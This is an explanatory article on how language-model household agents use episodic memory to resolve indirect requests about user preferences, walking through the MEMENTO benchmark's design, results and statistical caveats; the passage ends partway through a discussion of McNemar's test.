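# How language-model household agents handle indirect requests that depend on remembered user preferences

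## What a household agent remembers and how people refer to it

A household agent is a robot, real or simulated, that fetches, carries and tidies on request. Since about 2022, many researchers have used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to plan what these agents do. Such agents are called embodied because they act in a physical or simulated space. They can also keep records of past tasks, so a user who has explained once how they like the table laid can ask for the same thing later without explaining it again.

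A later request may use different words. Someone who taught the agent "my afternoon tea routine" might say a week later that they are about to have tea, or that they need waking up. An explicit reference uses the name under which the agent stored the preference or object, while an indirect reference points to the same stored knowledge without that name. Agents did worse with indirect references in the main experiment on the question, which had only 30 tasks and two models released in 2024. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) introduced the experiment as part of MEMENTO, a test of how agents use remembered preferences. The paper's agent is simple and fully described, so it makes a convenient standard case.

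Suppose that on Monday a user tells the agent to bring the teapot and the white cup from the kitchen counter to the living-room table, put them next to each other, and remember: "That's my afternoon tea routine." The agent does so. On Thursday the user asks for the same thing again by saying "Can you set my afternoon tea time routine?" Thursday's request is quoted from MEMENTO, while Monday's is invented and modeled on MEMENTO's instructions, which give an order and then add something like "That's my dinner setup".

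### How the agent works through a task

The language model picks skills from a fixed list, and other software turns each choice into movement. The agent in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* has seven motor skills: navigate, pick, place, open, close, explore and wait. Four perception skills let it find an object, a room or a receptacle (a piece of furniture that can hold things) and get a short description of an object. Calling Done ends the task. The agent cannot do anything outside this list, such as boil water.

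At the start of a task, the software searches the old records and puts the few that look most relevant into the prompt, together with the new instruction, a description of the house and the list of skills. The model replies with a thought (a sentence or two of reasoning) and one skill call. The simulator carries out the call and returns an observation in text, which the model uses to write its next thought and skill call. This repeats until the model calls Done. This format is called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The prompt also includes practical advice, for instance that an agent which keeps repeating one action is probably stuck and should try another.

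The steps below illustrate how a successful run for Thursday's tea might go. Some rows combine two or more rounds of the loop.

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| In Monday's record the teapot and the white cup went to the living-room table. I need to find the teapot. | FindObjectTool[teapot] | teapot_0 is on counter_22 in the kitchen |
| The house has two cups. I should check which one is white. | DescribeObjectTool[cup_1] | A white cup with a thin handle |
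| I will take the teapot first. | Navigate[teapot_0], Pick[teapot_0] | The agent is holding teapot_0 |
| The teapot goes on the living-room table. | Navigate[table_2], Place[teapot_0, on, table_2, None, None] | teapot_0 is on table_2 |
| The cup belongs next to the teapot. | Navigate[cup_1], Pick[cup_1], Navigate[table_2], Place[cup_1, on, table_2, next_to, teapot_0] | cup_1 is on table_2 |
| Both objects are in place. | Done[] | The task ends |

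Real runs are similar but involve more exploration. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to decorate the bedroom "as I like". The agent explores the bedroom, finds nothing to decorate it with, and goes to the living room, where it finds a plant container and a statue on the shelves. It carries them one at a time to the chest of drawers in the bedroom. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the agent averaged 16.5 model calls per task when the instruction stated everything explicitly.

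Every skill in these experiments works perfectly, so the agent never drops a cup or mistakes a bowl for one. The designers wanted its failures to come from how it used its memory. A real robot would also make mistakes in handling and recognizing objects.

### The map of the house and the records of past tasks

The agent has two stores of information. The first is a map, which the paper calls semantic memory. It is a tree with the house at the top, the rooms below it, and the furniture, objects and agents below the rooms. Each entry records a 3D position and current state. The simulator corrects the map at every step, so it stays current.

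The second store is episodic memory. Each record covers one past task and contains the user's instruction, followed by the full sequence of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations. The agent draws on this store at the start of a task and adds a record at the end.

To lay the tea, the agent needs both the map and Monday's record. The map gives the cup's position on Thursday, which may well be the sink, but contains nothing about tea. Monday's record contains the tea arrangement, but its position for the cup is three days out of date. The agent therefore has to take the starting point from the map and the destination from the record. Because the cup is listed as cup_1 in the map but called "the white cup" in Monday's instruction, the agent may also have to call for a description to find out that these are the same object.

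In this design, the tea routine is one sentence in an instruction, followed by a long log of walking, lifting and putting down. With only this episodic memory, the model has to pick the preference out of the log each time. Other designs add a user profile memory, a separate store that holds only facts about the user.

### Embeddings and top-k retrieval

After some months a household might have hundreds of records, so the agent puts only a few into the prompt. It selects them by turning each text into an embedding and comparing the embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together.

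A toy version with two numbers shows the principle. Let the first number measure how much a text concerns drinks and the second how much it concerns sleep. Thursday's request might get (0.9, 0.1), Monday's tea instruction (0.8, 0.2) and an instruction about preparing the bed (0.1, 0.9). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists q and r:

similarity(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

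The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so that only direction counts. The request scores 0.99 against the tea instruction and 0.22 against the bed instruction, so the tea record is the closer match. In a real embedding, a model learns the numbers from large amounts of text, and individual numbers don't have clear meanings such as "drinks".

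Top-k retrieval ranks all the records by this kind of score and gives the language model the top k. MEMENTO uses k = 5 by default and the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, and it searches only records from the same house. It uses the current instruction as the query and compares it only with the instruction at the start of each old record, not with the thoughts and actions that follow.

On Thursday, the agent can retrieve Monday's record only if the new request resembles what the user said on Monday, a sentence about a teapot, a white cup, a counter, a living-room table and an afternoon tea routine. A request that repeats the routine's name has a good chance of retrieving it, but one about feeling sleepy may be a closer match for the record about the bed. The model sees only the five best matches, so it can't use any other record during the task.

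### The task in symbols

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* writes the central step as a function:

φ(I, M) → g

I is the instruction. M is the memory, a set of records h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, one for each past task. The result g is the goal, a set of pairs (o₁, l₁), …, (oₘ, lₘ), each with an object o and the location l where it should end up. For the tea the symbols stand for the following:

- I is "Can you set my afternoon tea time routine?"
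- M is everything the agent has on record for this house. One of the records, say h₇, is Monday's.
- o₁ is the teapot and l₁ the living-room table.
- o₂ is the white cup and l₂ again the living-room table.
- g is therefore {(teapot, living-room table), (white cup, living-room table)}.

On Monday the agent did not need memory, because the instruction contained both objects and the place. In symbols, φ(I) → g was enough. Thursday's instruction contains no object or location, so everything in g has to come from h₇.

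In other requests, such as "put the mug my grandmother gave me on the table", the user states the location, and only the object is missing. MEMENTO uses the term "object semantics" for personal meanings attached to a particular thing. A "user pattern" is a routine, such as the tea routine, or a preferred arrangement of several things. Memory has to supply an object o for object semantics, and most or all of g for a user pattern.

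A second formula describes how the agent acts. The policy π takes the instruction, the memory and the observations and actions so far, τ, and produces the next action: π(I, M, τ) → a. The agent succeeds if the house ends up in a state that satisfies g. The agent has no separate part that computes φ, although the notation suggests that it works out the goal first and then carries it out. The language model reads the records, writes a thought and calls a skill, and any goal it is pursuing is at most implicit in its thoughts. If the cup ends up on the wrong table, an observer must therefore work backwards to tell whether the model misread the request or lost track of it later.

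The formula simplifies in two other ways. The model receives only the k records that retrieval selected, not all of M, so if h₇ is not among them, the model cannot identify the white cup by reasoning. A set of pairs also cannot express everything a user asks for, such as Monday's request to put the cup next to the teapot, or the order of steps in some routines. The software that scores MEMENTO's tasks does check such requirements. In the bedroom example, it tested that the plant container and the statue were both on the chest of drawers and next to each other.

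### Four ways to ask for the same tea

The goal g stays fixed while the request changes. MEMENTO makes its requests indirect by rewording them with synonyms, contextual cues and causal references. A contextual cue mentions the situation in which a preference applies. A causal reference mentions a reason, purpose or origin connected with the stored knowledge, and the agent must infer that knowledge from it. Including the explicit name, there are four ways to refer to the routine.

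| Way of referring | Request | Inferences on the way to g |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit name | "Can you set my afternoon tea time routine?" | The phrase matches the name in Monday's record. The record gives the objects and the place. |
| Synonym or paraphrase | "Could you lay out my four o'clock cuppa, same as always?" | A cuppa is a cup of tea. Four o'clock is in the afternoon. "Same as always" means a routine the agent has seen. That routine is Monday's. The record gives the objects and the place. |
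| Contextual cue | "It's nearly time for my tea. Could you get things ready the way I like?" | The first sentence gives an occasion. The user has a stored preference for that occasion. "Things" means the objects in that preference, and not whatever people generally have with tea. The record gives the objects and the place. |
| Causal hint | "I'm flagging and it's a long evening. Could you put out what gets me going again?" | The user wants to feel more awake. A drink with caffeine would do that. Of the drinks in the records, tea is the one this user has in the afternoon. The tea has a routine. The record gives the objects and the place. |

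The last inference is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how closely the request's wording matches the record and in what the agent must know to connect the two. For a paraphrase, it needs knowledge of the language. For a contextual cue, it must understand that a preference belongs to an occasion. It must also check the record instead of relying on its general knowledge of what tea usually involves, which could lead it to lay out milk and biscuits.

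Causal hints vary more than the others. The one in the table relies on general knowledge, because anyone can connect tiredness with tea. If the user had mentioned on Monday that the routine came from their grandmother, "Do the thing my grandmother taught me" would also refer to the tea, but the agent would need the record to work that out. If the reason is in neither the records nor common knowledge, no model can resolve the hint.

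Actual requests can fit more than one row. MEMENTO's indirect version of the tea request begins "I'm about to enjoy my afternoon tea" and then asks the agent to set things up to the user's liking. This is a contextual cue, but it also repeats "afternoon tea", which is most of the stored name. In another of the paper's examples, "my graduation gifted book" becomes "my book received to celebrate completing my studies". This paraphrases "graduation", but it could also count as a causal hint because it gives the reason for the gift. A third example replaces "my cozy reading setup" with a request to prepare the table "so I can read the book comfortably", which states a purpose and keeps the idea of reading. All three are fairly easy. "I'm flagging" would be a harder test because it shares no words with Monday's instruction.

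### Indirect, ambiguous and underspecified requests

An indirect reference has one intended target but does not name it. For example, if the agent has seen only one tea routine, "get things ready for my tea the way I like" must refer to that routine, and the agent has all the information it needs to identify it.

An ambiguous instruction fits more than one goal until the agent can tell from memory, the scene or the user which one is meant. "Bring me the cup" is a direct request, but it is ambiguous in a kitchen with two cups. An underspecified instruction leaves out details that the agent must decide. "Take the teapot and the white cup out of the kitchen" identifies both objects but gives no destination.

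In *Distill*, their work on how people specify tasks for robots, Li and Porfirio (2026) discuss a user who says "clean the spill" when several cleaning supplies are within reach. The user may well prefer the mop to the rag, but the instruction doesn't say so. An instruction can also leave out whether order matters. If a user tells a robot to take medication to the patient in one hospital room and make sure the patient in another gets dinner, the robot cannot tell whether the user cares which it does first.

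Requests that are both indirect and ambiguous are easy to find. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) begins with someone at a desk who remarks to a robot, "It's dark in here." The robot should turn on the lamp if it is evening and open the curtains if it is early morning. The remark is indirect because it names neither object, and ambiguous because the words alone fit both actions, so the robot has to use the time of day to choose between them.

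A request about tea can have all three features. Suppose the agent's records contain two routines: afternoon tea for one on the living-room table, and Sunday tea with the good china in the dining room. On a Sunday afternoon, with a visitor in the house, the user says "I'm about to have tea." The reference is indirect because the user names neither routine, and ambiguous because both routines fit. It is also underspecified because, even after choosing the living-room table, the agent lacks the information to decide whether to bring a second cup.

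These features call for different remedies. Better retrieval or better reasoning can be enough to resolve an indirect reference. They help with an ambiguous instruction only if some fact, such as the hour, decides between the candidates. Otherwise, the agent has to ask or guess. If a detail is missing, the agent may find it in memory or fall back on a sensible default. The difference also affects how to read test results. An agent that fails on a purely indirect request has made a mistake, while an agent that picks the "wrong" tea on that Sunday may only have been unlucky. Researchers use these terms loosely. MEMENTO calls its reworded tasks "ambiguous instructions", although each rewording has one intended goal, and "indirect reference" is the better description.

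### Statements that serve as requests

"I'm about to have tea" is grammatically a statement, not a request. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do more with sentences than describe the world. For example, saying "I bet 10 dollars on that" is making a bet. John Searle later sorted such speech acts into five classes. Representatives convey something the speaker believes to be true, directives are attempts to get the listener to do something, commissives include promises, expressives include apologies, and declarations include "You are fired!" In an indirect speech act, the speaker performs one kind of act by performing another.

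Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, illustrate this with "The ice is thin," which by itself describes a pond but warns children who are about to step onto it to stay off. They also built pairs of situations in which the same sentence is direct in one and indirect in the other. "It's nice outside" answers a wife who has asked about the weather, but it is a suggestion when she says it to a husband who has spent the day on the couch. A listener who has only the sentence cannot tell the two uses apart. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* treats the problem as inference about what the speaker believes and intends. The remark about tea is a request only if the user thinks the agent is listening and can lay the table.

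Some indirect requests are so common that they work like idioms. "Could you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, and a simple rule can turn it into a command. No such rule covers "I'm about to have tea", which might equally explain why the user is leaving the room.

According to Mavridis (2014), in *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication*, the talking robots of the 1990s accepted a small number of fixed commands, and requests were the only speech acts they could handle. They could not interpret a remark that the room is quite hot as a polite way of getting someone to open the window. Lu, Wu and Chen (2016), in *Understanding User Instructions by Utilizing Open Knowledge for Service Robots*, distinguished task-oriented instructions such as "serve a meal" from desire-oriented ones such as "I am thirsty". Their robot looked up desires in a database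 of common sense collected from internet users, which links "feel thirsty" to offering a drink and breaks "serve a drink" into steps such as getting a glass and getting a bottle. They tested the system on 11,885 tasks and 467 desires from that database.

The lookup gives every thirsty person the same kind of help. A household agent with a memory should do better, because this user, when thirsty at four o'clock, wants a particular cup on a particular table. The agent has to work out whether the user wants something done and which stored preference they have in mind. A request can be indirect about either or both. "Could you set up my afternoon tea routine?" is an indirect speech act with an explicit reference. "Set things up the way I like for tea" is a direct command with an indirect reference. "I'm about to have tea" is indirect in both ways.

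### How often people speak to robots this way

The best count comes from Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*. They had 49 people give three orders each to a small wheeled robot. In one setting the robot was a waiter and participants ordered courses of a meal, and in the other it knocked down towers of cans. A hidden operator controlled the robot, a method known as Wizard of Oz. For roughly half the participants, the robot acted on indirect requests. For the rest, it took them literally, so it replied to "I need a salad" with "Thank you for sharing that interesting fact" and didn't bring one.

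Of the 295 task-relevant utterances, 52% were indirect speech acts, and 69% of participants used at least one. On average, 75% of a participant's utterances were indirect in the restaurant task, compared with 16% in the tower-demolition task, though individuals varied widely in both. Asking for tea at home seems more like ordering in a restaurant than demolishing towers, but people have less reason to be polite to their own appliance than to a waiter, so the household figure could fall anywhere between the two.

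Participants were slow to give up indirect requests. One asked the robot waiter that understood only literal requests for water about ten times, using "can I have", "I'll take", "can you bring me" and "I would like to have", before "My order is water" worked. The median participant needed six utterances to complete the task with this robot, compared with four with the robot that understood indirect requests. Seven people said afterwards that they would be more direct next time, all of them from the group with the literal robot. One explained that "it gets confused when I talk like a normal casual person".

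Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) also report that people tend to phrase directives to robots indirectly, especially where social conventions are strong. Their paper includes an early analysis of the restaurant data that Williams and colleagues later published in full, so it is not independent confirmation.

It is less clear whether people speak to robots as they speak to each other. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues asked 33 people to teach both a human and a humanoid robot how to arrange boxes and cans in a room. They found no difference in the share of instructions that people phrased indirectly, and concluded that politeness carries over to robots. But among participants who believed the robot was autonomous, 71% used at least one indirect request with the human and only 29% with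 the robot. Among those who believed a person was operating it, the figures were 50% and 56%. The difference between the two groups in this human-robot gap just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), and with so few people neither result deserves much confidence. Still, a household agent is autonomous, so these figures are a reason not to assume that people will talk to it as they would to a housemate.

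In interviews for *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025), participants most often mentioned politeness as their reason for making indirect requests. The 36 participants assembled, sorted and polished objects with a robot that either understood indirect requests or did not. Hidden operators again controlled the robot. People whose robot understood indirect requests rated the teamwork as more fluent and trusted the robot's performance more. The requests included "Can you move it to here please?" and fragments such as "And the last one", which meant that the robot should turn the object to its last unpolished side.

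All these studies counted or varied the form of the request, but none measured how often people refer to a remembered preference without naming it. The restaurant customers said "I'd like" or "could I get", but then they named the dish. In the workshop tasks, the objects were on the table between the person and the robot, and no one had to refer to anything from an earlier day. There is reasonably good evidence that people make requests through questions and statements, but no comparable count of indirect references to stored preferences. Two of MEMENTO's authors wrote its 30 reworded requests, so those don't show how often people make such references.

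Such a count would also depend on the agent. Williams and colleagues noticed that participants kept using a wording once it had worked. For example, the customer who got water by saying "My order is water" then said "My order is two cakes" and "My order is noodles". A user whose agent responds only to "my afternoon tea routine" will probably learn to say exactly that, and that household's records would then contain few indirect requests.

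## How MEMENTO tests memory of user preferences

In MEMENTO, an agent attempts the same household task twice. The first instruction contains everything the agent needs to know, while the second leaves out something that the agent can find only in its record of the first attempt. Taeyoon Kwon, Dongwook Choi and colleagues presented the test in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They tested six language models from 2024, so the scores don't indicate what current models can do.

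### One task, two instructions

The first attempt is the memory acquisition stage. In an example from *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, the user tells the agent to move a cup to the living-room table and adds, "The cup is blue. That's my favorite cup!" The agent carries out the order and records the run. In the memory utilization stage, the house is reset to its starting state, and the user asks the agent to move "my favorite cup" to the living-room table. Another cup is beside the blue one, so the agent needs the record to tell which is the favorite.

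Each attempt consists of a scene S, an instruction I and a goal g. Only the instruction changes:

- Acquisition: (S, I_acq, g), where φ(I_acq) → g
- Utilization: (S, I_util, g), where φ(I_util, h_acq) → g

Here h_acq is the record of the first attempt, and φ again stands for working out the goal.

An agent can fail the second attempt by picking the wrong cup, or by planning badly, such as repeating a useless action or stopping too early. Planning failures should be about as common on the first attempt, because the house, the objects and the goal are the same. The difference between the two success rates therefore mainly measures the effect of having to use memory.

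The drop in the utilization stage may understate how often the agent's memory fails, because the prompt in that stage also contains five old records. These serve as worked examples of how to search a house and carry things, so they may help the agent with parts of the task that don't involve preferences.

The designers also ran the utilization instructions without any records. The agents struggled, which confirms that most of these requests need memory. When agents couldn't tell which of two similar objects the user meant, they tended to pick one at random and carry on. Some would have been right by luck, so a success in the utilization stage doesn't always mean that the agent used its memory.

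### Requests that need two memories

A single-memory task needs one record. A joint-memory task combines two requests from the same house, such as "Move my favorite cup to the living room table" and "prepare my light breakfast setting". The agent has to satisfy both, using a different record for each.

The designers calculate the drop on a joint task by subtracting its success rate from the average for the two original tasks. In a hypothetical example from *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, an agent succeeds 60% of the time on one original task and 80% on the other, for an average of 70%. If it succeeds 40% of the time on the joint task, the drop is 30 percentage points.

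That comparison makes the agent's memory look worse than it is, because the agent must get both halves right. If the success rates are 60% and 80% and the halves don't affect each other, an agent with perfect memory would complete both only 48% of the time, which is 22 points below the 70% average. Having to complete two tasks therefore accounts for 22 points of the 30-point drop. The distortion is much smaller when the original rates are high. GPT-4o averaged about 94% on the tasks that went into its joint requests, so this effect would explain only about 5 points of its drop.

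### From a tidying task to a personal request

MEMENTO's underlying tasks come from the test portion of *PARTNR* (2024), a collection of 100,000 everyday tasks in ordinary language. Language models generated the tasks, a simulator tied them to actual houses, and people helped filter them. Many involve moving several objects, sometimes in a particular order or into a particular arrangement. MEMENTO runs the tasks in Habitat 3.0, a simulator of home interiors, with a simulated Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

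MEMENTO's developers first removed tasks that included actions only a human could perform and tasks in which any object of the right kind would do. "Bring one apple to the kitchen table", for example, doesn't depend on a preference for a particular apple.

The agent has no camera images, but it can call up 1,920 short descriptions that GPT-4o wrote from pictures of the objects. Like the perfect motor skills, these descriptions keep a robot's physical limitations from affecting the results.

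For tasks about personal objects, the designers then added a distractor, another object of the same type placed next to the target, such as a red cup beside a blue one. In the original houses, the target was often the only object of its type, so an agent told to fetch "my favorite cup" could succeed by fetching the only cup.

GPT-4o then invented the personal knowledge and wrote both instructions. For a task about an object, it received the original order and the object descriptions, and chose the most plausible kind of personal meaning:

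- ownership, such as "my cup"
- preference, such as "bread from my favorite bakery"
- history, such as a travel souvenir
- a group of things that belong together, such as "my travel essentials"

It did the same for user patterns. The acquisition instruction combined the original order with the personal knowledge and, for object tasks, a description of the object. The designers asked for a utilization instruction that was short, natural and difficult to carry out without memory.

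### Six filters and a feasibility check

The designers then used six filters, each for a different kind of faulty instruction. Several annotators independently applied four of the filters to a sample of instructions. The designers measured the annotators' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. They left out the other two filters because strict controls during generation had made agreement on them nearly perfect.

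| Filter | Example of a fault | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic misalignment | The record has "my favorite cup", but the request has "my cup" | 0.75 |
| Instruction inconsistency | The first instruction is to take something from A to B, the second only to place it at B | 0.87 |
| Triviality | The request gives enough detail to complete the task without memory | 0.58 |
| Redundancy | "My usual morning cup" repeats "the cup I usually use in the morning" from an earlier task in the same house | 0.57 |
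| Environment inconsistency | The instruction calls the target cup red, but it is blue and the distractor is red | Left out |
| Temporal irrelevance | The request mentions "today's temperature" on a later day | Left out |

Agreement between annotators was moderate by the designers' description, with an average alpha of 0.69. Triviality had one of the two lowest values, so annotators often disagreed about whether a task needed memory at all, and MEMENTO depends on tasks that do. Agents did not do well in the run without records, which is some evidence that not many trivial requests got through.

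The redundancy filter also makes the test easier than some homes would be. The designers removed tasks that relied on similar personal knowledge in the same house, so an agent should rarely have to distinguish between, for example, everyday afternoon tea and Sunday tea with the good china. A household that had used an agent for a year would probably have many similar routines like these.

Finally, GPT-4o attempted each remaining task, and the designers dropped any that it failed five times in a row. This removed 31 tasks (13.4%) and left 201. Some of the 31 were probably impossible or badly worded, but others may just have been hard, so dropping them gave GPT-4o a small advantage in later comparisons with other models.

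For the same check, *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* reports a 95% confidence interval of 75.5% to 84.4% for the success rate on the 201 remaining tasks. GPT-4o's success rate in the main acquisition run was 95.0%, well above that range. If both figures came from the same kind of instruction, the baseline could vary between runs by more than GPT-4o's entire drop on single-memory tasks.

### The finished test

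MEMENTO has 438 tasks in 12 houses. The acquisition stage has 201 tasks, matched by 201 single-memory tasks, of which 89 concern object semantics and 112 concern user patterns. The other 36 are joint-memory tasks: 12 pair two personal objects, 12 pair two user patterns, and 12 combine one of each.

The gold memory is the record containing the knowledge a task needs. If the search returns five records without it, the software replaces one of them, chosen at random, with the gold memory. The main results therefore measure how well agents use a memory they already have and don't include the effect of failing to find it.

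The scoring software comes from PARTNR. It checks positions and order, and can also require that the agent use the same object throughout. The success rate counts only tasks in which the agent met every condition. Percent complete gives partial credit, so an agent that meets three of four conditions gets 75%.

### Success rates with one, two and three memories

The four larger models each completed at least 90% of tasks when the instruction stated everything they needed to know. They did worse when they had to use memory, although the prompt always included the gold memory.

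| Model, all from 2024 | Everything stated | One memory | Two memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 85.1%, or 20 more failures in 201 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started only a point lower but fell 30 points, so the two models were similarly good at ordinary tidying but not at using memory.

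The designers also tested two much smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B completed 35.0% of single-memory tasks and 8.3% of joint ones, while Qwen 2.5 7B completed 27.4% and 5.6%. Both had trouble even in the acquisition stage, where they often relied on common sense to tell two similar objects apart instead of requesting a description. Their low scores in the utilization stage therefore reflect weak planning as well as weak use of memory.

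Comparisons between models also call for caution because each model worked from records of its own first attempts, including the clumsy ones. When the designers substituted short, successful runs, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 35.0% to 59.2% on single-memory tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 63.7% to 70.1%, while GPT-4o fell from 85.1% to 80.6%. Even the record of a failed attempt begins with the user's instruction, which includes the preference, so the smaller model's gain probably came from having a better example of how to do the task.

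On tasks that required two memories, GPT-4o completed 23 of 36. The designers report this as a drop of 30.5 points and attribute it to difficulty coordinating memories. Much of the drop, however, would be expected simply from asking for two things at once. An agent that succeeds on 85.1% of single requests would complete two unrelated ones about 72% of the time, or roughly 26 tasks out of 36. GPT-4o fell three tasks short of that, which could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B also came within about three tasks of the totals predicted by the same calculation. Llama 3.1 70B is the exception. It completed 3 tasks, while its single-memory score would predict about 16.

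On the joint tasks, GPT-4o met 86.7% of the conditions on average, which means that its failed tasks were about 63% complete. Its failed single-memory tasks were only about 20% complete. This difference would fit an agent that often satisfied one of the two requests in a joint task and got the other wrong.

A further experiment with three memories gives better evidence of a coordination problem. MEMENTO combined requests in threes to make 41 tasks and tested two models on them. GPT-4o completed 9 tasks (22.0%) and Qwen 2.5 72B completed 3 (7.3%), while their single-memory scores would predict about 25 and 12. Those gaps are too large to be explained by chance or the extra work alone, though a longer task also gives an agent more time to lose track of its instructions.

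Four undergraduates, by contrast, completed all 20 tasks selected for them, using a text interface and the same five records that the agents received. The selection included joint tasks and some that GPT-4o had failed. The students' success suggests that the records contained the necessary information, at least for those 20 tasks. The students took longer than the agents but were better at noticing their mistakes and changing course.

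### Personal objects and user patterns

On single-memory tasks, the models' success rates fell only slightly when the request concerned a personal object, but much more when it concerned a routine or arrangement (a "user pattern"). GPT-4o had 20 extra failures on these tasks. If almost none were among the 89 object tasks, nearly all were among the 112 user-pattern tasks, where its success rate would have fallen by up to 18 points.

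The designers found that user patterns didn't involve more work, since both types of task required nearly the same number of object-location pairs. They concluded that the difference lies in the kind of knowledge, and that models have trouble with the sequences of actions that make up a routine.

Object requests and user-pattern requests leave out different amounts of information, even though MEMENTO has equal numbers of pairs for each. Memory has to supply only the object for "my favorite cup", but most or all of the goal for "my light breakfast setting". An agent that picks at random between two cups will be right half the time, but it is much less likely to guess a whole breakfast setting. Models may well find sequences difficult, but this difference in guessing would also lower their scores on user patterns, even if they missed the relevant record equally often in both cases. Separating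 the two explanations would require object tasks that leave out as much information as the routines do.

The advantage of object tasks also shrank when a request combined two personal objects. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 20.8 points on these requests, but there were only 12 of them, so the drop amounts to two or three tasks.

### How the construction excludes most indirect references

Indirect requests had little chance of getting into MEMENTO's main test, such as a user asking for the cup they always reach for after telling the agent about "my favorite cup". The prompt for writing object tasks told GPT-4o to refer to the relevant objects "only using their stored semantics", which in practice meant repeating the label from the acquisition instruction. The semantic misalignment filter then removed requests that no longer matched the record, and its standard example of a fault is a request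 for "my cup" where the record has "my favorite cup". The designers describe the main test as using "explicit references to prior interactions".

Keeping the name fixed mostly rules out the possibility that the agent failed because it didn't recognize what the user was referring to. If the wording had changed along with the need for memory, that failure would have been hard to distinguish from a failure to use the agent's record. The fixed name also makes the gold memory easy to find. When the similarity search returned five records, it missed the gold memory in only 3.5% of cases.

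Some requests in the test are worded more loosely, because the prompt for user patterns called for natural phrasing and did not require the stored wording. "Can you arrange the toys for playtime?" and "Could you decorate the bedroom as I like?" both sound more like contextual cues than names. Most requests, though, are closer to "my favorite cup", so the success rates in the main test mostly measure how well agents handle explicit references. To test indirect references, the designers reworded 30 tasks separately.

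## What happened when instructions stopped naming the preference

In an appendix, *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* reports a proof-of-concept experiment in which MEMENTO's designers reworded 30 requests so that they no longer named the stored preference. With the new wording, GPT-4o completed 22 of the 30 tasks, down from 27, and Qwen 2.5 72B completed 16, down from 20. These were the only two models tested, and both date from 2024. The drops could be due to chance, since there were so few tasks, or to other changes in the wording.

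### How the requests changed

The researchers took ten tasks from each of three houses. Two of them worked together to write and check the new requests, which used contextual cues, synonyms or causal hints. As in the main test, each model first built its own records by attempting the fully stated versions of the tasks.

The paper prints three of the 30 pairs.

| Request | Removed | Added | Kept |
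|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon tea | "time routine" | The user is "about to enjoy" the tea; "things"; "as I like them" | "my afternoon tea"; a question asking the agent to set something up |
| Reading at the dining table | "my cozy reading setup" | "as I prefer"; the purpose of reading; "the book" | The dining table; the ideas of reading and comfort |
| Graduation book | "graduation gifted" | "received to celebrate completing my studies" | "my" and "book"; a candle and a clock, both described by their looks; the destination |

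The tea request grew from 8 words to 16, but an agent would still find the right record just by looking for one that mentions afternoon tea.

The indirect version of the reading request no longer names the preference, but it mentions a book, which is probably one of the things the user wants on the table. The explicit version doesn't mention any object, so in that respect the indirect request is more informative.

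Only one phrase changed in the graduation request. The agent can recognize the candle and the clock from their descriptions, so it needs memory only for the book. With one distractor beside the target, an agent that did not understand the new phrase would still have about an even chance of picking the right book. Few people would say "my book received to celebrate completing my studies", so a model might fail because of the awkward English rather than the missing name.

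### The scores

| Model, both from 2024 | Wording | Tasks completed | Success rate | Percent complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 27 of 30 | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | Indirect | 22 of 30 | 73.3% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Original | 20 of 30 | 66.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Indirect | 16 of 30 | 53.3% | 59.6% |

GPT-4o and Qwen each completed about a fifth fewer tasks when the instructions stopped naming the preference, so there is no sign that GPT-4o, the stronger model, handled the change better. GPT-4o still completed more tasks with the indirect wording than Qwen did with the original.

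GPT-4o's success rate fell by 16.7 points when instructions stopped naming the preference, compared with 9.9 points in the main test, when instructions stopped stating everything and the model had to use memory. On 30 tasks, the difference between those drops would be only about two tasks.

The percent-complete scores also show how far the agents got in the tasks they failed, since every completed task counts as 100%. With the indirect wording, GPT-4o's eight failures averaged about a quarter complete, and Qwen's fourteen averaged about 13%. Most of these can't have been near misses, since an agent that took the candle, the clock and the wrong book to the stand would probably score about two-thirds. The low averages suggest that the agents usually got most of an arrangement wrong or gave up early, rather than mixing up a single object.

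Qwen's average percent complete fell by 15.5 points, more than its four lost tasks can explain. Even if all four had gone from fully complete to nothing done, the average would have fallen by only 13.3 points. Qwen must therefore have done worse on at least one more task. It may have made less progress on a task it also failed with the original wording, or it may have newly failed more than four tasks and completed some it had previously failed.

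### Whether the drop could be chance

The paper labels the original scores "baseline" without defining the term. They are almost certainly the models' results on the same 30 tasks with the original requests, because both scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 30. Qwen's 66.7% is also close to its 67.2% on all single-memory tasks and far from the 91.0% it reached when the instructions stated everything.

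If the tasks are the same, McNemar's test is suitable for comparing the scores. It uses only the tasks whose outcome changed between the two wordings. If the wording made no difference, some outcomes might still change by chance, but a change from success to failure would be as likely as the reverse. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

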